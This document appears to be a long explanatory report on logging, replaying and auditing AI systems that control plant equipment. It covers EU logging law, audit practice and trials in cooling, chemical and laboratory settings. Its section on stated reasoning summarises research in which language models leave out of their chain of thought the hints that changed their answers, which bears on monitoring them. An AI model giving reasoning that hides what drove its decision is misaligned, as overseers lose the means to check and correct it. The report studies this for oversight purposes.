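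Hagar used this method to test how stored memories affect an agent's choice of sources. Six LLMs answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials with fixed search results. Adding a memory that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. Choosing news sources is very different from heating a tank, but the result shows that one stored sentence can greatly change an agent's choices when everything else stays the same.

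The method can miss a cause if another input would prompt the same request. Suppose a page of the manual also recommended 82 °C. Removing either the note or the page alone might change nothing, because the other would still prompt the request. The engineer would have to remove both to see the effect.

Changing an input can also create a situation that could never occur. If the engineer lowers the latest temperature to 60 °C but leaves the previous reading at 80 °C, the tank appears to have cooled by 20 degrees in 10 seconds. The agent may then react to the sudden drop rather than to the lower temperature. She should change the related readings too, or keep the change small. With text, it is better to replace the note with a harmless one of similar length than to delete it.

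These tests show which inputs influenced a decision, but not how the model combined them. That is enough for most repairs. For example, if a vague shift note makes the agent ask for too much heat, the plant can change how staff write notes or stop passing them to the agent.

### What the AI's stated reasons are worth

Many LLMs write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not be what caused the decision, though it is easy to read it that way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 17 of the 27 about autonomous systems presented them as a way to make a model interpretable.

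Suppose the tank's agent had written, "The temperature is steady, so a higher set point will increase production." The replays contradict this plausible explanation. Changing the temperature and removing the production targets made no visible difference, while removing the shift note, which the agent didn't mention, made a large one.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured how often models leave an influence of this kind out of their written reasoning. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a cue added, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". They kept the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer, and another LLM judged whether the reasoning mentioned the cue's influence. Merely repeating the cue's words did not count.

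With the professor cue, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. The rates for two other reasoning models were 47% and 68%. Rates were lower for subtler cues. When a black square marked the suggested answer, the three reasoning models described its influence in 17 to 35% of cases. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost none of the models described the reply's influence on their changed answer. The figures are approximate because models also switched answers 1 to 5% of the time without any cue.

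A larger test found that models acknowledged hints more often, but still not reliably. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave six kinds of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second way of judging the same cases gave 82.6% overall, so the rate depends partly on how acknowledgement is judged.

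The lowest rate in Young's main results, 35.5%, was for a hint that the model had chosen a particular answer in an earlier conversation. This could be a concern for equipment because an agent controlling a tank may see its own earlier commands in every cycle. Young also searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the supplier makes the reasoning available, a plant should save both the reasoning and the short explanation shown to the operator.

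Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests confuse an incomplete account with a false one. A model's calculation involves far more than a paragraph can describe, so some omissions are inevitable. They replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. In some settings this often changed the model's answer, which means the model had been relying on the reasoning even though the reasoning left out the hint. When they sampled the reasoning 16 times per case, one small model mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases. Two others stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely increased mentions of less conspicuous hints.

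Their argument is a good reason not to call every omission deceptive. It helps an investigator less, because a cause the agent left out is missing from the text even if the rest is true.

Hint tests are also limited as evidence about plants because they use exam questions and hints chosen by the researchers. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4 follows such hints much less often than earlier models, which leaves fewer cases to study. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes this finding but defends the method. Developers' reports from 2026 give no reason to rely on written reasoning alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor than the previous model and calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading its reasoning.

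The argument for saving the reasoning anyway is that it can be useful even when it is incomplete. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, accepts that not all of a model's reasoning should be taken at face value. But its experiments suggest that the reasoning may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad that a model uses to remember and plan during a difficult task. On this view, reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task than when the model could easily answer without it.

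Written reasoning can also reveal a misunderstanding that no sensor reading would show. If the tank's agent wrote "the manual allows 82 °C for this tank", the engineer could check the manual and find that the 82 °C limit is for a different tank. She would have a likely source of the error in minutes, without testing every paragraph of a 45,000-character prompt.

She should still treat the statement as a lead and test it by removing that page from the recorded input and replaying the decision. If the requests for 82 °C stop, she has evidence that the page mattered. If they continue, something else may be prompting them, and correcting the manual may not be enough.

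### When the model has changed or gone

All these tests require the model that made the decision. A plant that runs its own model can keep a copy, which takes little storage. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. But if the model runs on a supplier's servers, the plant usually can't copy it, and the supplier may change or retire it.

A provider's update to the model can go unnoticed because the model's name may stay the same. Hagar therefore records both the name requested and the identifier the provider reports. TRACE can also run its tests in random order, so that an update partway through is less likely to affect only one set of results. If the engineer instead ran all 50 unchanged replays on Monday and all 50 without the shift note on Friday, they might mistake the effect of an update between those days for the effect of the note.

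Young faced this uncertainty with DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged hints about 36 percentage points more often than earlier researchers had reported. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, but the hosting service may also have updated the model. Because DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, someone could use a saved copy to test whether an update explains the difference, but only the supplier could do this for a closed model.

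A plant can watch for unannounced changes by sending the supplier the same set of recorded inputs every week. If the share of replies requesting 82 °C falls from 60% to 20%, the service has probably changed. The plant should run its replays and input-change tests soon after an incident, while the version is still available, and save the results with the trace. Its contract could require the supplier to give notice before retiring a version and to keep a copy for as long as the plant keeps its records.

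Once the old version is gone, the records can still show what information the agent had and what it requested. The engineer can give the replacement the same inputs, but the result only shows how the replacement behaves. If the replacement keeps the set point at 80 °C, that may be reassuring about tomorrow's batch, but it doesn't explain why the old version requested 82 °C.

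## What do laws, standards and auditors require?

How long a plant must keep its operating records depends on where it is, what its equipment does and whether the AI has a safety role. In the European Union, the two most important laws are the AI Act, which covers AI across the economy, and the Machinery Regulation, which covers the design of machines. The EU amended both in July 2026, so many older guides give the wrong dates.

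### Logging under the AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. An AI that controls equipment can be high-risk in two main ways. It may be a safety component of critical infrastructure listed in Annex III, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Or it may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift, covered by a law listed in Annex I.

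The European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of the Act's record-keeping rule, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to include events relevant to these purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider, usually the company that supplies the system, to monitor it after sale
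- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation

The article lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. It doesn't mention proposed commands, limit checks or valve positions. If the invented tank's AI were high-risk, its refused request for 82 °C would seem relevant to all three purposes, but the AI's provider would have to decide.

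*Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of deployers. Neither article requires anyone to combine the supplier's logs with the plant's, so the plant needs to settle that in its contract.

Six months is often too short a time to keep logs. A customer may complain about an overheated batch after eight months, and gradual valve wear may take a year to cause trouble. The Act's requirement to keep logs for a suitable period could justify keeping them longer, but the Act gives no figure. Data protection law can also set a different period for personal data such as operators' names.

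### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For systems in Annex III, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under Annex I, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear, so companies shouldn't plan on another extension.

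Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to a type and model, so a new unit of an old model can be exempt too. A plant that relies on the exemption will need a version history to show that the design is the same. This could be difficult for the hotel controller described earlier, which produces new weights every night. Its learning method may stay the same for years while its behaviour changes, and the amended article doesn't specify which of these counts as its design.

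The Omnibus also redefined the term "safety component", which could matter more to a plant than the dates. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to the law's introductory notes, a system meant only for automation or better performance has no safety function.

The tank's AI automates heating, so its purpose doesn't make it qualify. It might still qualify because its failure could leave a steam valve open and overheat the tank. The plant could argue that the separate trip would cut off the steam before anyone was hurt, but a regulator could answer that trips also fail. The definition doesn't specify how much weight to give a backup. An AI that decided when to trip the tank would clearly qualify.

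### Where AI in machinery now belongs

The AI Act's logging articles (12, 19 and 26) would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery, but the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's articles, including these, do not apply. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. They must reflect Articles 12 and 19, among others, and apply by 2 August 2028.

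Manufacturers will probably face logging duties like those in the AI Act. A factory that only uses a machine may have no equivalent duty to keep its logs for six months, because Article 26 isn't on the list of articles that the new requirements must reflect.

The position of other product laws, including those on lifts and pressure equipment, has not changed. The Commission can still limit the AI Act's logging requirements for products covered by these laws if the laws give equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

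| Role of the AI | Main EU rule on its logs | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk safety component of a lift or pressure equipment | AI Act, unless the Commission limits it | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk safety component of machinery | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to come | 20 January 2027, and by 2 August 2028 for the additions |
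| Improves output, and its failure endangers nobody | No high-risk logging duty | None |

### The Machinery Regulation's own records

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains its own record-keeping duties, which apply from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), gives the original date of 14 January, which the EU later corrected.

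The regulation defines machinery broadly, as linked parts that serve a particular purpose and have a drive system, with at least one part that moves. A motor-driven stirrer would probably make the invented tank a machine under this definition. The duties fall on the manufacturer, and a plant that builds a machine for its own use counts as its manufacturer. A plant that adds an AI to an existing machine also takes on these duties if the original manufacturer didn't plan for the change and the change creates or increases a danger that requires certain new protective measures.

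Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to build in three kinds of record:

- **Software changes.** The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, whether or not the change was legitimate.
- **Interventions and safety software.** The machine must support a log of data about interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. The log must cover five years from each upload.
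- **Safety decisions.** If the control system has "self-evolving" behaviour, it must record data on how software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions. The data must be kept for one year.

"Intervention" probably has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of an operating record. The regulation doesn't define the word, but elsewhere uses it for access to a machine's hardware or software, and the five-year period starts when software is uploaded. On that reading, the log would include a technician's work on the tank's safety software but not the operator's closing of the hand valve in the invented trace.

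The five-year and one-year records are kept "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine complies, if the authority makes a reasoned request. They don't have to contain every temperature or valve command, so a plant that wants to find faults or reconsider a limit needs a fuller record.

### Is a trained model "self-evolving" if it no longer learns?

The answer affects both the one-year record and whether an outside body must assess the product before sale. The European Parliament's summary lists self-evolving safety components that use machine learning among the products that need this assessment. But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and most machine-learning models stop learning before installation.

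Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the rules cover these frozen models because they acquired their behaviour by learning, which makes their response to an unfamiliar situation hard to predict. A network that detects dangerous faults in a machine can misjudge a new kind of fault even if its weights never change. If the rules covered only models that keep learning, they would also miss most machine-learning systems in use.

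The wording favours the narrower reading, because "self-evolving" ordinarily describes something that is still changing. The regulation's list also refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and "self-evolving" would add little to that phrase if it applied to every trained model. Intertek itself accepts that continuous learning brings separate problems, such as behaviour that drifts and needs repeated validation. It also sells assessments of AI systems, and it doesn't name the research or experts behind its reading.

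The hotel controller learns nightly, so it would count as self-evolving on either reading. A frozen version of the tank's AI would count only on Intertek's reading. An LLM agent is harder to classify because its weights may be fixed while its stored notes change. In all three cases, the duty to record decisions applies only to software that performs a safety function, such as deciding when to trip the tank.

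A manufacturer can choose how long to keep records without resolving the dispute, because storing a year of the invented tank's entries costs less than arguing over the definition. An outside assessment can cost far more, so the manufacturer should ask the assessment body how it interprets the definition before finishing the design.

### The two logging standards

Neither law specifies how to design a log, and two standards are meant to fill that gap. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this division as deliberate, with the international standard supplying the technical content and the European one linking it to the law.

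Standards are usually voluntary, but EU law gives manufacturers a reason to follow them. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a product made to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Under the Omnibus, AI standards written for the AI Act can also create this presumption for machinery until machinery has AI standards of its own.

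VDE, a German electrical engineering association, summarises a draft of the ISO standard in *EU AI Act* (2025). The draft requires logging during routine operation, when automated monitoring checks the system, and when a person intervenes. Error entries include the failed operation, any retries, the fallback used, who received a warning, and how the system recovered. Entries also include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

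Most of these fields suit equipment, but the draft doesn't require a fixed layout. Its annex gives a sample data structure that manufacturers can adapt, so a manufacturer could follow the draft and still store a single "valve" value instead of separate fields for the command and the position.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the text of prEN 18229-1, is more helpful on what to record. It defines an event as a "change of states of any type" or a change in circumstances. Its examples include a new temperature measurement, a device switching on or off, an alarm, and a drop in the accuracy of the AI's predictions. A note adds that the absence of an expected change is an event.

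That note covers the missing valve movement in the invented trace. But the definition doesn't clearly include an AI's decision to leave a valve alone, which also needs an entry.

The draft's basic definition of traceability is the "ability to trace the AI system and its history". According to the draft, Article 12 requires logs that let someone reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or provider to verify that the AI matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose.

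This is a lower standard than an engineer needs. In the invented trace, a log of the AI's version, readings and commands could show that the AI behaved as intended, but it wouldn't locate the fault, which was in the valve. The draft does tie how long logs are kept to the possible harm, unlike the AI Act's six-month minimum. If the harm would be irreversible, the logs have to be kept until someone can identify and attribute it.

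Neither the international standard nor the European one was final in June 2026. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* listed its standard as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production work left, so a plant should check for the finished version before writing it into a contract. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027, which would leave manufacturers about six months before the first high-risk rules apply.

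### Rules from medicine manufacturing

Medicine manufacturers have worked under detailed rules for electronic records for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule, 21 CFR Part 11, dates from 1997 and requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time, and its meaning, such as review or approval.

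Annex 11 of the EU's manufacturing guidelines has similar requirements. Manufacturers have to document the reason for changing or deleting important data, and review their audit trails regularly. A regular review would catch a recorder that had been dropping entries for weeks, which a plant might otherwise discover only after an accident.

Storage periods depend on the product. Suppose the invented tank heats a medicine with a shelf life of three years. US rules generally require the manufacturer to keep a batch's production records for at least one year after the batch expires, or about four years in total. EU rules require keeping them until one year after expiry or five years after an authorised person certifies the batch, whichever is later. In this example, the later date is five years after certification, which is ten times the AI Act's six-month minimum.

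The European Commission's draft Annex 22 on AI, published for consultation in July 2025, makes the distinction that the Machinery Regulation leaves unclear. For critical uses, the draft allows only models that don't learn during operation and always give the same output for the same input. It says LLMs should not be used for these purposes.

Under that draft, a frozen controller with no random element could be eligible to heat the medicine, but a similar controller that learned nightly, like the hotel's, would not be. The restriction rules out some possible improvement so that inspectors can test the system once and replay it later. That is reasonable for medicines, where a patient usually can't tell that a batch has overheated, but it would be harder to justify for a building's air conditioning.

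### How an audit works

An auditor checks actual records against these requirements. Suppose she is examining one year of the invented tank's operation. She should choose the period herself and ask for the original entries, since an exported summary may leave something out.

The auditor checks for gaps by counting control cycles. At one cycle every 10 seconds, the year should contain 3,153,600. The archive has 3,153,240, so 360 cycles, or one hour, are missing. She also checks the log for signs of alteration, then finds out what else happened in that hour. If the valve's controller kept its own log, she can recover the commands it received. If not, she can report only that the AI stayed within its limits in the recorded cycles, not that it did so for the whole year.

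A plant that keeps logs for only the six-month minimum would fail this step before it began, because half the year would be gone.

A compliance check should compare each command with the limit in force when the command was accepted. Suppose a plant raised its highest permitted set point from 80 to 82 °C at 09:00 on 15 June, and software finds 41 accepted set points between 80 and 82 °C during the year. The software would report no violations if it applied the current limit to the whole year, and 41 if it applied the old one. The context records show that 38 of the set points came after the change and three came before it, so only those three were violations.

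The checks accepted the three early set points between 08:00 and 09:00 on 15 June because a technician had loaded the new checking code an hour before the higher limit took effect. The AI's requests exceeded the limit still in force, but the checks should have rejected them, so the plant needs to correct how it introduces new limits. The auditor should count rejected requests separately, because they never reached the equipment.

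Software can check every set point, but a person has to judge whether an intervention was justified and whether its stated reason is true. The auditor therefore checks a sample of the interventions. If there were 144 in the year, she might choose 30 at random. For each, she compares the record with the alarm log and the operator's shift log, looks at what the AI had proposed, and interviews the operator if the accounts differ.

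A sample of 30 records is likely to reveal a widespread problem but can miss a rare one. If 14 of the 144 records gave a false reason, the sample would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If only two were false, the chance would fall to 37%. The auditor should therefore also examine every trip and every intervention close to a gap in the data.

A sample of recorded interventions will miss any that weren't recorded. She can look for those by comparing the AI's log with the equipment's own log, as described earlier.

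**Recompute the reported outcomes.** Suppose the plant reports that operators responded to alarms in two minutes on average. The alarm log contains 20 alarms. The operators responded to 19 of them, in an average of two minutes, and the plant left out the other because nobody responded before the tank tripped five minutes later. Counting that alarm as five minutes gives:

(19 × 2 + 5) ÷ 20 = 2.15 minutes

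The average hardly changes, so the plant's figure looks almost right even though it doesn't show that one alarm in 20 had no response before the trip. The auditor should report that alarm separately and find out why nobody responded.

### When good records aren't disclosed

An audit can also fail when a company keeps good records but doesn't tell officials what is in them. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

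The car had recorded the dragging, and Cruise employees knew about it when they met officials the next day. They played a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, the employees intended officials to see the dragging in the video for themselves, but internet problems disrupted playback in some of the meetings. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also left the dragging out.

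California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The fact missing from the report was already in the company's data, so more detailed logging would not have prevented any of this.

Keeping logs and reporting what they show are separate duties. The AI Act has its own article on reporting serious incidents, and the Omnibus requires the new machinery rules to reflect that article too. But a report can leave out something important even when every sentence in it is true. After the invented valve fault, the plant could write that the AI stayed within its limits, the operator closed the steam line, and the tank did not trip. An auditor who compared that report with the full trace would learn that the recorder had detected the stuck valve almost five minutes before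 the alarm and that the laboratory had rejected the batch.

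## What have trials of AI-controlled plants recorded?

People outside a plant can usually learn about a trial of an AI on working equipment only from what its operators and suppliers publish, just as the officials who dealt with Cruise depended on what the company showed them. Some operators and suppliers have published only announcements, while others have published enough for outside scientists to dispute the results.

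### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind developed software that recommended settings for data centre cooling equipment. Operators decided whether to follow the recommendations. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the cooling systems used around 40% less energy as a result. But the operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out, so Google let the AI control the cooling directly at several data centres.

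*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the AI receives readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards any action in which it has low confidence. From the rest, it chooses the one that should use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks this choice against a second set of limits before carrying it out. Operators can switch back to conventional rules at any time, and the AI loses control automatically if it breaks a safety limit.

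Google compared the energy used per unit of cooling with the level before AI control. The improvement grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. This measure accounts for changes in how much cooling the servers needed, but not for the weather, and cooling takes less energy in winter. Google plotted a twelve-month average, which would normally smooth out the seasons, but the AI had been in control for less than a year. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the weather or other changes at the data centres.

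Gamble and Gao explain that Google gave the AI narrow limits, accepting smaller savings for greater safety, and planned to widen them later. They don't publish those limits or report how often the local control system rejected a command or how often operators took over.

### Two buildings on alternating days

DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane, a building-management company, to adapt the method to commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the two live cooling experiments mentioned at the start, one on a university campus and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

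Every five minutes, the AI read 50 of the 176 available measurements and chose 12 settings. At one site, for example, it could set each chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52 °F and run up to three chillers. It had to respect two kinds of limit:

- **59 limits on commands.** Software could enforce these exactly, because it could check each command before sending it.
- **24 limits on measurements**, such as a maximum water temperature. The AI could only predict whether a command would break one of these. It used ten neural networks for the prediction and left a wider safety margin when they disagreed.

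About 5% of the time, the AI tried a promising command whose result was uncertain, to learn from it. An operating record should mark these commands as experiments so that engineers don't mistake them for faults.

The AI could take control only after an operator turned on a switch. It lost control automatically if it broke a limit by too much or found no permitted command. DeepMind and Trane could each stop it by hand, but then only Trane could turn it back on.

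The trials lasted three months at each site, with the AI and Trane's rule-based controller in charge on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects didn't count towards the other's result. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. An invented example shows why this matters:

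| Conditions | Rule-based controller | AI | AI's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool hours | 100 kW | 90 kW | 10% |
| Hot hours | 200 kW | 190 kW | 5% |

Suppose 60% of the AI's hours are cool, compared with 40% of the rule-based controller's. The AI would average 130 kW and the rule-based controller 160 kW, so the AI would appear to save 19%. If cool and hot hours are equally common overall, comparing the controllers separately in each condition gives a saving of 7.5%.

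The measured savings were 9% on the campus and 13% in the other building. The AI and the rule-based controller kept within the measurement limits at similar rates. These results are more convincing than Google's because the trials compared the controllers on the same equipment in the same months. But the trials avoided the extremes of summer and winter, and the AI saved less in hot weather and when demand was high, so the savings over a whole year could be lower. On the other hand, the teams had tuned the rule-based controller before the trials, which gave it an advantage over those in most buildings.

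The system also changed during the trials. Some limits conflicted with one another and left the AI with no permitted command. Other limits prohibited actions that the rule-based controller was already taking. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to correct or relax these limits. They also fixed software and repeatedly changed how the building's controls carried out the AI's commands. The AI's savings grew over time, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from these changes, more training data or cooler weather.

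Luo and colleagues eventually trained the AI only on data from its own days in control, although they had about ten times as much from the rule-based controller. The rule-based controller had sent nearly the same commands throughout, so a model trained on its records learned to ignore the commands and predict energy use from the other readings. A plant with a large data historian may likewise have little evidence about commands that nobody has tried.

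A set point can also be misleading without the temperature readings that explain it. In one case, the water in a shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F. A chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F in the pipe. An auditor who saw only the set points might have recorded a violation.

Luo and colleagues published charts of the results, but not the underlying readings or the number of times the AI lost control. They also don't explain why one trial paused in August. In March 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still described the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting deployment.

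### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that a learned controller had run part of a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures, and this one purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The AI adjusted two valves to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had previously set these valves by hand because changes in the weather upset the plant's automatic controls.

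The AI first learned on a simulator. The companies then checked its commands against live data and past data, including data from periods with problems. Before the AI took direct control, operators entered its proposed valve settings themselves. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and its emergency shutdown system. Staff could stop the AI and return to the ordinary controls.

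Yokogawa reported that all the products met their specifications and that "basically, no human intervention was required". The word "basically" leaves room for some interventions, and the company gave no count. In a later Yokogawa interview, *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because they were nervous about it moving the valves in ways they hadn't considered. Nobody in the interview says whether anyone stopped it. If the operators left the AI running, a log of interventions would miss these calls, although they are useful evidence of how much the operators trusted it.

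The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the AI. According to the companies, the plant used 40% less steam under the AI than under manual control, and no problems occurred even though the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C.

The 40% saving can't be compared directly with the savings in Luo and colleagues' trials, because the baseline was manual control and not a tuned automatic controller. The companies also compared steam use under the AI with earlier steam use, instead of alternating between the AI and manual control. They don't state which earlier period they used or whether production was similar.

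The accounts also conflict about which version of the AI was running. The 2023 announcement says the same model remained in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as a strength. The later interview describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns, or "model" may mean the general design in one and a particular version in the other. The difference matters because a year with one unchanged controller is stronger evidence of robustness than a year with two. Logging a version number with each command would show which version was running.

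The AI was still in use at the time of the interview and kept the liquid within 5% of its target level. The staff hoped to narrow that to about 2%. None of Yokogawa's three accounts gives the number of measurements the AI read, how often it read them, the limits on its valve commands, or any raw data. Without the interval, outsiders can't estimate how many commands it sent. Over the 35 days, one command every five minutes would total 10,080 for each valve, while one every ten seconds would total 302,400.

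### A laboratory that judged its own results

Meters could measure the outcomes for the cooling systems and the distillation column, such as energy and steam, but in a materials laboratory, software may have to decide whether an experiment worked. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that tries to make compounds predicted by computer calculations.

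The researchers chose the target compounds. For each one, the AI selected a set of powders and a heating temperature, and robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace and ground up the product. The robots then measured the product by X-ray diffraction, in which an eight-minute scan produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared this pattern with patterns calculated for known and predicted compounds, and estimated how much of each compound the product contained. If the target made up half the product or less, the AI could try another recipe.

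The researchers limited the AI to ingredients and targets that were stable in air, and excluded targets containing certain toxic or radioactive elements. The AI also couldn't heat a sample for longer than the standard four hours, or regrind and reheat it. People loaded the powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with hardware faults. Szymanski and colleagues report an average exception rate of about 3.9% across the laboratory's stations over a year and a half of operation, which includes this trial.

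The A-Lab trial lasted 17 days and tested 353 recipes. The original paper called the targets novel compounds and reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58.

The A-Lab reported the software's identification of each product as the outcome and also used it to make later decisions. If the software wrongly detected the target in a powder, the A-Lab could stop looking for a better recipe. The A-Lab also stored the reactions it inferred and used them to skip recipes whose results seemed predictable, so one wrong identification could affect the search for other compounds.

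### The outside re-analysis

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of these problems in 35 of the 36 products that they counted as claimed successes:

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurements very poorly | 18 |
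| The structure fitted to the measurements differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence showed that the atoms were in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerned the order of the atoms. In a predicted compound, magnesium and nickel atoms might occupy separate fixed positions, while in a known compound with the same ingredients, they might be mixed at random across those positions. For one compound of magnesium, manganese, nickel and oxygen, the predicted order should produce a certain peak at 59% of the strongest peak's intensity, while random mixing should produce it at 33%. The A-Lab's fitted model greatly overestimated this peak, which suggests that the predicted order was absent.

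Sometimes the A-Lab's diffraction measurements couldn't distinguish the ordered version of a compound from the mixed one. For example, the two versions of a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen have almost identical diffraction patterns. Leeman and colleagues found that known compounds could explain the measurements, so they saw no reason to infer a new one.

The critics, Leeman and colleagues, had to recover the measurements from published charts. Their software had trouble reading the measured points, so they added together the calculated pattern and the residuals, which the charts also showed. They acknowledge that this gave them lower-quality data than the originals, and they also lacked the instrument's settings. They don't claim that their own identifications are definitive.

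In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues revised the result in *Author Correction*. They re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and judged the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the AI's training data by mistake. The corrected success rate is 63% (36 of 57 targets), down from 71%. The researchers explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

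These 36 successes differ from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. Their count included two compounds made with human help and left out seven products in which the target made up less than half the sample.

The two groups also judge success differently. Szymanski and colleagues accept a product with partly mixed atoms if its composition and basic structure match the target. Leeman and colleagues want evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted, because without it the product may be a known compound. Their standard is better for a claim of discovery. The corrected results are still evidence that the A-Lab could carry out experiments and adjust its recipes. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) also distinguishes this ability from discovery.

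*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a later study, which made seven of 16 target compounds, six of which had apparently been reported before. The paper also notes that powder diffraction can reveal mixing only if researchers fit both an ordered and a mixed structure to the measurements. Software that tests only the expected structure can find a good match and miss another that fits just as well.

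### Newer trials

A larger A-Lab study, *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), accounts for every sample. The robots couldn't recover 26 of the 1,035 samples as powder, and the researchers excluded another nine because the analysis was poor, leaving 1,000. Software again identified the products, but human experts then evaluated its results, which is a sensible response to the earlier errors. However, a fixed formula set the heating temperatures, so the study is better evidence about the robots than about an AI's choices.

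According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the A-Lab's researchers know what went into the furnace in each experiment and what came out, but they still have no record of which reactions happened in between. A new furnace system should record the whole sequence as it happens. That could show, for example, whether a target material never formed or formed briefly and then broke down.

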